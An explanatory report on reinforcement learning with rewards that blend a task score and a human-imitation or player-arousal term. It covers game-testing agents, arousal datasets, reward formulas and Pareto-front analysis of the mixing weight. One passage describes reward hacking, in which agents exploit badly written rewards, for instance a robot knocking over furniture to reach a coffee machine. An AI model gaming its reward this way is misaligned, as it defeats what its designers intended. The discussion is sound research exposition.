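# Weighted sums of a task reward and a human-imitation reward

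## What are the two rewards, and why add them together?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Some designers build that reward from two parts. One is a task reward, which measures success at a definite goal, such as scoring points in a game. The other is a human reward, which usually measures how closely the agent resembles people, either in what they do or in what they feel. The designer multiplies each part by a weight, adds the results and trains the agent to maximise the total.

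Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect*, built such an agent for *Endless Runner*, a simple arcade game in which an avatar runs constantly along two lanes while the player switches lanes and strikes at obstacles. Coins add points and each collision subtracts ten. The game speeds up every ten seconds and ends after two minutes. The researchers had recordings of 112 sessions of human play, along with each player's moment-to-moment reports of their own arousal, meaning the intensity of an emotional state, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The agent's task reward came from the score. It earned its human reward by getting into situations where people had reported about as much arousal as the average player reported at that point in the session. Most players' arousal rose as the game went on, so an agent that collected every coin but spent the late part of the session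 in situations players had found calm would get a high task reward and a low human reward.

### Learning from reward and learning from people

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and hands back a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, a system for animating simulated characters, write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. One run from start to finish, such as a two-minute game, is an episode. The agent's aim is a high return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode:

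return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Since chance affects most episodes, training aims to maximize the average return. A good policy may therefore pass up a coin now to avoid an obstacle two seconds later.

The environment fixes the states, the available actions and their consequences, but someone has to write the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That person often has only a loose description of what the agent should do.

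Imitation learning avoids some of this work by starting from recordings of people. *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025) lists three prominent forms. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict which action the human expert took in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour, then trains an agent on it. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the agent against a second model, which is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

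A weighted sum needs a simpler score for resemblance that the agent can earn like any other reward. Peng and colleagues reward their simulated character at each step for matching a clip of recorded motion. The reward increases as the character's joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions and centre of mass get closer to those in the clip. This human reward is based on behaviour, whereas the arousal reward in *Endless Runner* is an affect reward, which researchers compute from emotional states.

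Either kind of training can go wrong by itself. Peng and colleagues note that simulated characters rewarded only for moving forward tend to develop flailing limbs and lopsided gaits, because the reward doesn't penalize them. An agent trained only to imitate has little guidance in situations the recordings rarely cover. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a driving policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. Imitation alone did well in easy, familiar situations, but adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures by over 38% in the most challenging scenarios.

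### The formula, and a warning about symbols

Write T for the task reward, H for the human reward and w for the mixing weight, a number from 0 to 1. The agent then maximises

(1 − w)T + wH

At w = 0, only the task reward counts, so the *Endless Runner* agent plays for points regardless of what players felt. At w = 1, only the human reward counts, so the agent can crash into obstacles without losing reward as long as it matches the players' arousal record.

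When w is between 0 and 1, a gain of one unit in H makes up for a loss of w/(1 − w) units in T. At w = 0.5, one unit of H makes up for one unit of T. At w = 0.25, a gain of 0.03 in the human reward makes up for a loss of 0.01 in the task reward, and at w = 0.75, a gain of 0.01 makes up for a loss of 0.03. We can't use this rate alone to predict where training will end up, because that also depends on how much of each reward the agent can obtain.

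Designers can apply the formula at two points. *Affectively Framework* (Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues, 2024), a set of three games for training agents with emotional data, computes the blended reward at each time step. In *Endless Runner*, the researchers instead scored a whole route through the game, using the total points and the average closeness of the arousal match so far. The choice makes no difference for rewards that add up over an episode, because the return on a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the two returns. It can matter for an average over the route, which does not add up in this way.

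The meaning of λ varies between papers, so it helps to check which reward it multiplies. Most work on affect rewards uses λ for the share of the human reward. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), which trained a simulated car partly on a model of drivers' bodily stress, puts λ on the task reward instead, so λ = 1 in that paper is w = 0 in this report.

The reward terms also differ between papers. *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (Barthet, Liapis and colleagues, 2022) uses the *Endless Runner* formula almost unchanged, but both of its rewards are for imitation, one of players' arousal and the other of their behaviour. Setting λ to 0 there produces an agent that copies human play, including mediocre play. In *Affectively Framework*, the affect reward is for raising arousal as far as possible, whether or not the result resembles a human player.

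| Work | Weighted sum, in the work's own symbols | Equivalent w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* | λ × (matching players' arousal) + (1 − λ) × (game score) | λ |
| *Generative Personas* | λ × (matching players' arousal) + (1 − λ) × (matching players' behaviour) | λ as the share of affect; there is no task reward |
| *Affectively Framework* | λ × (raising arousal) + (1 − λ) × (progress in the game) | λ |
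| *Visceral Machines* | λ × (driving task) + (1 − λ) × (low bodily stress) | 1 − λ |
| *DeepMimic* | ωᴵ × (matching recorded motion) + ωᴳ × (task) | ωᴵ / (ωᴵ + ωᴳ) |

The last row has two separate weights, which need not add up to 1. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (2019) uses the *DeepMimic* reward almost unchanged but requires the weights to add up to 1. When the weights don't add up to 1, dividing both by their sum gives the equivalent w. This rescales the total reward without changing how any policies compare. A third notation, T + ηH, leaves the task reward unscaled and adds a bonus, which corresponds to w = η/(1 + η).

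### Why anyone wants the human term

Barthet and colleagues built the *Endless Runner* agent with game testing in mind. Studios pay people to play unfinished games and report what goes wrong, and a program could do part of that job. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which simulated players with different styles expose different aspects of the same game. It also places representative automated testing among the less established parts of the field, so believable testing still seems to be an aim of this research rather than an achievement.

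Some testing needs no human-imitation reward. At the publisher Electronic Arts, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Each new agent earned nothing for shots similar to those of earlier agents, so it had to find a new trick. Six of the tricks from the first run matched exploits that human testers had found in hours of manual play. An agent that hunts for exploits should be rewarded only for scoring, so w = 0 suits it. The researchers still wanted tricks that a person could carry out, and they got them by limiting the controls. The agent could act only once every five frames, and the software smoothed its stick movements.

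A designer who wants to know how ordinary customers will play, or where they will get excited, needs a different sort of agent, which is hard to make. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) observe that inhumanly precise aim gives a bot away, but removing the precision often leaves the bot too weak to be believable. Emotions rank high on published lists of what makes a character convincing, yet Świechowski and Ślęzak find no established computational model that simulates emotions accurately in games. In principle, rewarding an agent for matching what players reported avoids the need for such a model.

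People also need machines they can share a road or a team with. An agent that trains against copies of itself can become strong against anyone at chess, but in driving it may follow conventions that no human driver shares. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent instructed only to reach its destination safely may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They added a penalty for departing from a model of human driving fitted to only 30 minutes of data, and at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of test scenarios. The other road users in that test were recordings that could not react, so the result is good evidence that the agent fits in with human traffic patterns but weaker evidence that it would interact well with live drivers.

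The driving example also shows how much a score can leave out. Yu and colleagues warn of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a badly written reward by behaving in ways its designer never wanted. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, imagine a household robot that earns reward for getting closer to the coffee machine and knocks over furniture on its way. The designer could add a term for furniture, then another for each new problem. One earlier driving system needed nine individually tuned terms, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. Human behaviour already respects many rules that nobody thought to write down, so a reward for resembling it might teach the agent those rules without a separate term for each. But it can only teach what the human data contains, and a trace of players' arousal contains much less information about avoiding furniture than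 a recording of people walking around it.

Another reason to add the rewards together is to speed up learning. Many task rewards are sparse, meaning the agent acts for a long time before it receives anything. A driver's body reacts to a wall before the car hits it, and McDuff and Kapoor reasoned that a reward modelled on that reaction would give the agent continuous feedback and help it avoid some crashes while it learned. In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's hypothesis that emotion helps people make decisions, and test whether arousal data can guide an agent's search.

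Whether a lower task score counts as a failure depends on which of these motives the designer has. It may be acceptable if the designer also wants the agent to resemble people, but it is a failure if the human reward is there only to speed up learning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an exploration bonus that persists can pull the trained policy away from the best solution, which is one reason to shrink the bonus as training goes on. A human reward with a fixed weight w could cause the same problem, because the weight never shrinks.

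### From curiosity to arousal

Researchers used weighted sums of rewards before they applied them to emotions. They had long given agents intrinsic rewards, which encourage things like visiting unfamiliar states and have no direct connection to the task. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes adding such a reward to the task reward, each with its own coefficient, as the main way of using it. In 2018 McDuff and Kapoor kept the sum but replaced the curiosity reward with one based on predicted human stress. They also noted a similarity to imitation learning, since the signal came from a person, though from an involuntary response rather than a chosen action. In 2021 the *Endless Runner* study rewarded agents for matching players' own reports of arousal. The same group moved on to a racing game in 2022 and to the three games of *Affectively Framework* in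 2024.

The 2021 and 2022 experiments all use Go-Explore, a search method that *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced for games where rewards are sparse or deceptive (leading the agent into a dead end). Ordinary learning methods tend to lose track of promising places they have visited, or fail to get back to them because they keep trying random actions on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited states, grouped into cells of similar states, with the sequence of actions that led to each. It picks a cell, returns to it (often by reloading a saved game), explores from there, for instance with random actions, and records what it finds. A new cell always goes into the archive. If the cell is already there, the new route replaces the old one when it has a higher reward, or when it has the same reward and is shorter. In the arousal experiments, the reward in this rule is usually the blended one,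 so w works by changing which routes are kept. A second phase can train a policy that copes with chance events, but Barthet and colleagues left it out in 2021, as did both 2022 studies. Their search produced fixed routes through a game in which the same obstacles always appear at the same moments.

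## How is a person's emotional state turned into a reward?

*Endless Runner* is one of nine short games that researchers at the University of Malta built to collect records of players' arousal, as described in *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021). Three are racing games, three are shooters and three are platformers, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The researchers recruited 124 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each ten dollars for roughly 50 minutes. Participants played a game for two minutes, then watched the recording and marked how aroused they had felt at each moment before going on to the next game. The instructions described arousal as tension, excitement, exhilaration or readiness, and its opposite as boredom, calmness or relaxation. A fast game takes too much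 attention for players to rate their feelings while playing, so each arousal trace in the dataset is a recollection, prompted by a video of play from a couple of minutes earlier.

The rating tool, RankTrace, has a cursor that the player moves up or down while the video runs, drawing a line with no upper or lower limit. The study used the annotation website that *PAGAN* (2019) introduced, which also offers a tool with a fixed scale and one with only two possible answers. An open scale lets players rate a new moment higher than any before it, which they can't do on a fixed scale once they have marked the maximum. But the raw numbers are hard to compare between players. If one line runs from 0 to 4 and another from 0 to 40, the second player may have been more excited or may just have moved the cursor further. So the researchers rescale each session separately, setting its lowest point to 0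 and its highest to 1. This removes the difference in cursor habits, but it also removes any real difference in how excited the two players were, because even a bored player's session reaches 1 at some point.

Melhart and colleagues also discarded 121 of the 1,116 sessions. Some were incomplete or had nearly flat traces, but they removed 69 because the traces were too far from everyone else's. Most of those players had run into technical trouble or, more often, had marked good and bad events instead of high and low arousal. The rule is sensible, though it would also remove someone who felt calm when others were excited. Each of the 995 remaining sessions includes a log of the game's state, recorded about four times a second, so a program can look up what was happening at each arousal value. *Resource-Constrained Affect Modelling via Variance Regularisation Pruning* (2026) tests its arousal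 models on data from three of the games, including *Endless Runner* and the racing game *Solid Rally*.

### The 2021 reward, step by step

An agent has no arousal to report, so Barthet and colleagues borrowed a value from people. At each time window i, their program compares the agent's situation in the game with recorded moments of human play and finds the closest one. The arousal that the human player reported at that moment becomes h(i), the arousal attributed to the agent. The closest moment can come from any point in a session. The program then looks up the target, a(i), which is the average arousal of all players at the same time on the clock, whatever each of them was doing. The human reward is the average closeness of the two numbers over the n windows so far:

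H = (1/n) × Σ (1 − |h(i) − a(i)|)

Suppose the average player's arousal is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in three successive windows, and the agent is in situations where the nearest human players reported 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.4, so the rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0.6, and their average, H, is 0.83. The last reward is the lowest because the average player is fairly excited in that window, while the agent is in a quiet stretch.

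A second agent that stays in middling situations, with h(i) always at 0.5, earns 0.8, 1 and 0.8, so H is 0.87. It scores higher than the first agent even though its arousal never rises while the players' more than doubles. The formula rewards being close to the players' arousal on average, with no bonus for following the shape of their curve.

The lookup avoids training a separate model of arousal. However, the agent can reach situations that no recorded player was in, and Barthet and colleagues suggested that a trained predictor might handle those better. To save computing time, they searched only a small subset of the sessions for the closest match, which further limits the arousal values the lookup can return.

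### Later versions of the matching reward

With a single nearest neighbour, one unusual player can determine h(i). The two 2022 studies, both set in *Solid Rally*, use the five closest moments. They compare moments on 32 game features, such as speed, rotation and score, and give closer ones more weight. If four neighbours at distance 1 reported an arousal of 0.5 and a fifth at distance 4 reported 1.0, a plain average would be 0.6. Weighting each neighbour by one divided by its distance gives 0.53, so the distant outlier has little effect.

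Both studies also square the closeness, so the reward for each window is (1 − |h(i) − a(i)|)². A small difference still gives most of the reward, but a difference of 0.4 gives 0.36 instead of 0.6.

In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet and colleagues tried two further variants. One divides the squared closeness by 1 + σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the five neighbours' arousal values, so the agent earns less in situations that players felt differently about. The other drops the sliding scale. A window earns +1 if h(i) falls inside the 95% confidence band around the target and −1 if it falls outside. Applied to the first agent in the example above, with invented values for σ and a band reaching 0.15 either side of the target, the four versions give:

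| Time window | h(i) | a(i) | σ | 2021 reward | Squared | Squared and discounted | Confidence band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −1 |
| Average | | | | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The standard deviation of arousal values between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.5, so even total disagreement among the neighbours discounts the reward by only about a third.

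The confidence band is stricter than it sounds, because a 95% confidence interval for a mean shows how precisely the data estimate the mean and is a poor guide to how much individuals vary. The target in *Play with Emotion* was the mean arousal trace of 27 expert players. If their arousal at some moment had a standard deviation of 0.25, the band would extend only about 0.1 either side of the mean. If their arousal were also normally distributed, about two thirds of the experts would fall outside the band and earn −1. Adding more players would narrow the band further, even if people's feelings varied just as much.

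### Matching, maximising and minimising

All the rewards above reward the agent for matching a human trace. *Affectively Framework* rewards it for raising arousal, and uses changes in arousal instead of levels. Barthet and colleagues cut the human sessions into three-second windows, marked whether arousal went up or down from each window to the next, and dropped the steps where it barely changed. Every three seconds of play, the program finds the five human transitions most similar to what the agent has just been through and computes the weighted share that went up. If all five are equally close and three went up, the reward is 0.6. This number measures how far the five transitions agree that arousal rose, not the level of arousal or the size of the rise. Between these updates the affect reward is zero.

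A reward built without the stable steps treats every situation as exciting or calming, including the many in which most players would not have moved the cursor. In the analysis by Melhart and colleagues, which counted changes under 10% as stable, 77% of steps across the nine games were stable.

Rewarding an agent for matching players' arousal and rewarding it for maximising arousal can encourage opposite behaviour. When the average player's arousal is 0.3, an agent in a situation rated 0.9 receives 0.4 under the 2021 matching formula, but it would receive 0.9 if the reward were simply the arousal level. *Play with Emotion* trained both kinds of agent in *Solid Rally*. The maximising agent's arousal had almost no agreement with the experts' trace, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the matching agent scored 0.75. The maximising agent kept swerving off the road, and Barthet and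 colleagues suspect this was because players had marked their own mistakes as highly arousing. This is plausible, since arousal covers frustration as well as delight.

McDuff and Kapoor had the opposite aim for their simulated car, whose human reward was higher where their model predicted less bodily stress in a driver. This isn't imitation either, because an agent that found a calm spot would earn a high human reward even if every real driver was tense at that point.

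The matching formula can express all three aims. If the target is 1 throughout, 1 − |h(i) − 1| equals h(i), so the agent maximises arousal, and if the target is 0, it minimises arousal. Only the target trace makes the reward human-like, and the formula would work just as well with a target no human produced. Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) use this freedom in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, where the agent builds racetracks instead of driving on them. A simulated car drives each new track, the program estimates an arousal trace for the drive, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the area between that trace and the designer's chosen target. The agent built loops and runs of alternating bends for high-arousal targets and simple, straight tracks for low-arousal ones.

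### Whose arousal is it?

The value h(i) is a report by a person who was once in a similar place in the game, and it affects the agent only through the reward. None of these numbers describes a feeling in the agent, although Barthet and colleagues wrote in 2021 of agents that "feel" as a human would. A separate line of research gives agents simulated emotions that influence their decisions. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* covers that work and mostly leaves out the emotions of human users.

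The lookup is a rough guess even about people. Melhart and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from game data whether a player's arousal had gone up or down. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 82.5% depending on the game, where guessing would get 50%. *Endless Runner* was among the games where arousal was easier to predict. The researchers hadn't tuned the model, so a better one may be more accurate, but in some games the logged state gave this model little information about how the player felt.

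A different weakness of the target is that a mean trace may match no single player. When Barthet and colleagues sorted *Solid Rally* players for the racetrack study, they found two groups of skilled players with opposite trends. The "excited experts" became steadily more aroused as the race went on, while the arousal of the "unexcited experts" rose sharply at the start and then slowly declined. Suppose the two groups are the same size and their arousal levels late in the race are 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so an agent in situations rated 0.5 gets full reward even though it matches neither group, while an agent that reproduces either group exactly gets 0.7.

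The obvious remedy is to average over fewer and more similar people. In *Generative Personas*, Barthet and colleagues divided 108 *Solid Rally* players into 27 experts, 32 advanced players, 19 intermediates and 30 beginners. Each group had its own target trace, and the program looked for neighbours only within the group. But the researchers formed these groups from how people drove, so the expert group could still contain both excited and unexcited players. The 2024 study found these two kinds of expert by sorting players by both score and arousal. *Generative Personas* notes that the formula would also accept one player's trace as the target. The target would then be something a person really reported, but it would include that person's slips with the cursor.

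### Can arousal ratings be subtracted?

A more basic objection is to the subtraction in |h(i) − a(i)|, which only makes sense if the gap between 0.2 and 0.4 means the same as the gap between 0.6 and 0.8. Many emotion researchers think ratings are ordinal, which *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) defines as having a clear order but no notion of distance. If so, we would know that a player was more aroused at one moment than at another, but not by how much.

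In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021), one of whom also worked on the arousal agents, make the case for treating emotions as relative. They draw on psychological theories in which people judge an experience by comparing it with what they have just experienced and what they remember. If that is right, the same rating may mean different things early and late in a session.

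They also cite a study in which several people rated the same recorded clips on a fixed scale. Agreement on the average level of activation, which is closely related to arousal, was acceptable at 0.73 (researchers usually want at least 0.7 on this measure). Agreement on the size of rises and falls was lower, at 0.53 and 0.55. This matters because the reward depends on levels at particular moments, and therefore on the size of the changes between them.

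The evidence is mixed. Those raters were judging recordings of other people, whereas the AGAIN players judged themselves on an open scale. Ratings of overall emotional intensity did much better, at 0.74 for rises and 0.68 for falls. Yannakakis and colleagues report that in other experiments on intensity, scales rebuilt from pairwise comparisons had meaningful distances between values. They take this as a sign that the problem is in turning feelings into numbers, and that the feelings themselves may have a metric structure, though they add that this may not hold for anything other than intensity.

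Rescaling each session makes the problem worse. Suppose two players' raw arousal ratings at four moments are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 0, 5, 8, 10. Both players became more aroused at every step, so in ordinal terms they agree completely. After rescaling, the third moment is 0.2 for one player and 0.8 for the other. The 2021 formula treats this as a large emotional difference, but the two records may differ only in how far one player pushed the cursor at the end.

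In 2021, Barthet and colleagues acknowledged that taking numerical differences between normalised traces could bring back the subjective biases that the open scale was meant to avoid, and they called for a reward better suited to ordinal data. Both 2022 studies kept the subtraction, though *Generative Personas* proposed predicting changes from one window to the next instead. The 2024 studies do use changes: *Affectively Framework* uses them to maximise arousal, and the racetrack study uses them to fit a chosen target. This still involves some arithmetic, because researchers must choose how small a change counts as no change. The racetrack study set that threshold at 0.15. Outside games, *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) also models how fast a rating changes, on the grounds that people struggle to place their feelings consistently on a fixed scale.

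### Emotional rewards from language models

The lookup needs a large set of annotated sessions for every game. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025) tested whether language models could supply these annotations. They gave the models frames from videos of 20 shooter games and asked whether viewers' engagement had gone up or down. The best set-up scored 0.60 on average, where 1 is perfect. It used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The models beat older machine-learning methods but generally fell short of the human annotations. The study didn't use the answers to train an agent.

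Researchers training chatbots have replaced the human with a simulated one. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate a person in need of support, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the person's next message. The conversation stops when the person's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

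This reward is for improving someone's mood. It isn't based on matching a human trace, and there is no separate task reward because comforting the person is the task. Wang and colleagues call the score verifiable because the simulator derives it in explicit steps from the person's character and the conversation so far. But the score is still one language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel, and by default the same model played the user in training and in the main test. When they tested their best chatbot on a more reserved simulated user, its average score fell from 79.2 to 59.6.

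*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a coarser score, closer to the ordinal view. A simulated user reacts to several alternative replies at the same point in a conversation, and each reaction counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The method then rescales the scores across the alternatives, so a reply earns credit for doing better than the others. If a customer is angry about a lost booking and most replies would leave them angry, a reply that calms them to neutral earns a good reward.

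## What does the weight do to the best policy?

We can plot any policy as a point (T, H), where T is the average task reward it earns and H is the average human reward. Changing the weight w can change which point has the highest weighted sum, but it doesn't move the points, so we can work out much of its effect before training an agent.

Suppose training can produce three policies, each described by its task reward and human reward, in that order. A, at (0.9, 0.5), plays well but not much like a person. B, at (0.6, 0.8), scores lower on the task but plays more like a person. C, at (0.7, 0.6), is between them on both rewards. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) defines one solution as dominating another if it is better on at least one objective and worse on none. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the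 points of all such policies make up the Pareto front. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal because, in any pair of them, one has the higher task reward and the other has the higher human reward.

### The switching weight

A and B have the same total when

(1 − w)T_A + wH_A = (1 − w)T_B + wH_B

Moving the task terms to one side and the human terms to the other gives (1 − w)(T_A − T_B) = w(H_B − H_A), and solving for w gives the switching weight:

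w* = (T_A − T_B) / [(T_A − T_B) + (H_B − H_A)]

Policy A has the higher total when the weight is below w*, and policy B does when it is above. In the example, moving from A to B loses 0.3 of task reward and gains 0.3 of human reward, so w* = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If we doubled every human reward, w* would move to 1/3 even though the policies would be the same. A separate section covers this effect of rescaling.

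| Policy | (T, H) | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| C | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.60 |

C never has the highest total. It beats A only when w is above 2/3 and beats B only when w is below 1/3, and no weight meets both conditions. To tell whether a policy between A and B can ever win, it's enough to check its total at w*. If it loses there, A beats it at every lower weight and B beats it at every higher one. At w = 0.5, C would need a T + H above 1.4 to win, but its T + H is 1.3.

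So maximising a weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal policy. It can't choose a dominated policy when w is strictly between 0 and 1, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. It can choose one when w is 0 or 1. For example, at w = 0, a policy at (0.9, 0.2) ties with A, so a perfect optimiser might return either.

### Why a higher weight cannot lower the best human reward

With perfect optimisation, raising w never lowers the best policy's H and never raises its T. To prove it, let P be a best policy at weight w and Q a best policy at some larger weight v. Write x = T_P − T_Q for the task reward lost in moving from P to Q, and y = H_Q − H_P for the human reward gained. So far, either could be negative. Because P is best at w and Q is best at v,

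(1 − w)x − wy ≥ 0

vy − (1 − v)x ≥ 0

Adding the two lines gives (v − w)(x + y) ≥ 0, so x + y is not negative. The first line rearranges to x ≥ w(x + y) and the second to y ≥ (1 − v)(x + y), so x and y are not negative either.

This holds for any game and any front, whether or not the policies act randomly, but it assumes that T and H are exactly the quantities in the sum. If an agent trains on the squared closeness of two arousal values and the researchers then report a correlation, the correlation can fall as w rises without contradicting the result. Many training methods also add a bonus for acting randomly. With this third term, the same steps show only that H − T never falls as w rises, so T and H could both rise.

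### What it means when an experiment breaks the rule

If the researchers report the right quantities and H still falls as w rises, at least one of the two inequalities is false, so at least one agent has a lower total at its own weight than the other agent would have there. Both agents' T and H are enough to work out which. The same check can find a failure when H rises. If training at w = 0 gives (0.70, 0.40) and training at w = 0.25 gives (0.75, 0.60), the first agent wasn't the best available at the task, because the second scores more points.

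The cause may be noise, if the researchers measured T and H over too few episodes. If the gap remains after more measurement, training stopped at a policy that wasn't the best for its weight. This may be chance, in which case the gap should appear in only some runs when the researchers repeat training from different random starts. Or the weight may have affected learning. The human reward could have guided the agent to good task play that it would never have found from the score alone, as McDuff and Kapoor hoped. This effect should recur at the same weights from run to run.

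Small errors can produce large violations when two policies are nearly tied. Suppose policy P earns a task reward of 0.70 and a human reward of 0.70, while Q earns 0.79 and 0.59. At w = 0.4, Q is slightly better, with a total of 0.71 against 0.70 for P. At w = 0.5, P is slightly better, with 0.70 against 0.69. If each run returns the slightly worse policy, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 appears to cut the human reward by 0.11 and raise the task reward by 0.09. A single reversal between neighbouring weights is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond small errors.

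There is some direct evidence that weighted rewards can be hard to learn from. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured each objective's gradient, the direction in which training would change the policy to improve that objective, in simulated control tasks. The gradients opposed each other in 36 to 53% of training steps, and combining the objectives early shrank the learning signal by 60 to 65%. Some opposition is unavoidable, since at the best compromise the policy can't gain on one reward without losing on the other. The better evidence is that the same kind of weighted sum gave broader Pareto fronts than earlier methods when the researchers limited each objective's update separately and applied the weights afterwards.

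Weights at the ends of the range can also cause problems. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained single networks that take the weights as an input. Some of these networks produced a few outliers near the extreme weights, where one reward drops out completely. They attribute the outliers to difficulty learning the policy there.

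### Long stretches without change, then a jump

The best policy stays the same between switching weights. With A, B and C, a perfectly trained agent plays like A at every weight from 0 to 0.4 and like B at 0.6. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.4 narrows A's lead over B from 0.3 to 0.06, but behaviour doesn't change until the lead is gone. A researcher who tested only weights up to 0.4 might wrongly conclude that the human reward had no effect.

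Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. There are two states, and at each step the agent has a 50% chance of staying where it is, whichever action it takes. In the first state it chooses between the reward pairs (5, 1) and (1, 5), and in the second between (10, 1) and (5, 2). The discount factor is 0.5. For an agent that starts in the first state, the return works out as 1.5 times the pair it chooses there plus 0.5 times the pair it chooses in the second state. Treating the second number in each pair as the human reward, the four policies that don't randomise give:

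| Choice in first state | Choice in second state | Return (T, H) | Best when w is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | 0 to 0.5 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | 0.5 to 0.83 |
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | 0.83 to 1 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | never |

The last policy is in the same position as C. None of the other three dominates it, and no weight selects it.

Each switch in this table changes the action in just one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, in almost all problems with finitely many states and actions, neighbouring deterministic (never randomising) policies on the front differ in a single state. But a small change to the policy can change the results a lot. The first switch here nearly halves T and quadruples H. In a game, the one state might be a fork near the start, where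 the choice changes everything the agent meets afterwards.

We can't tell from this how wide the steps will be in a particular game. A game with millions of states may have so many switching weights, so close together, that T and H appear to change smoothly.

### The objection from concave fronts

The standard complaint about weighted sums concerns policies like C. C lies below the straight line from A to B, in a dent in the front. Researchers call such a stretch concave, and a weighted sum never selects a policy from it. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that combining several objectives into one number has fundamental limitations as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies, and that systems should produce a set of policies that approximates the front.

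The usual demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, and every step costs one point on a separate time objective. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three methods on a version whose front is concave and contains ten solutions. They trained one agent on a weighted sum and another with Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear rule that looks at the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Each used 11 weights in steps of 0.1, with 400,000 training steps per weight. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it learns a whole set of undominated solutions at once. They averaged the results over ten runs:

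| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume (true front: 801.84) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Hypervolume is the area that the solutions dominate, measured from a poor reference point. The weighted sum reaches 97% of the true value with only two solutions, because the reference point is so far away that the most valuable treasure accounts for nearly all the area. The gap is therefore easy to miss when looking only at hypervolume.

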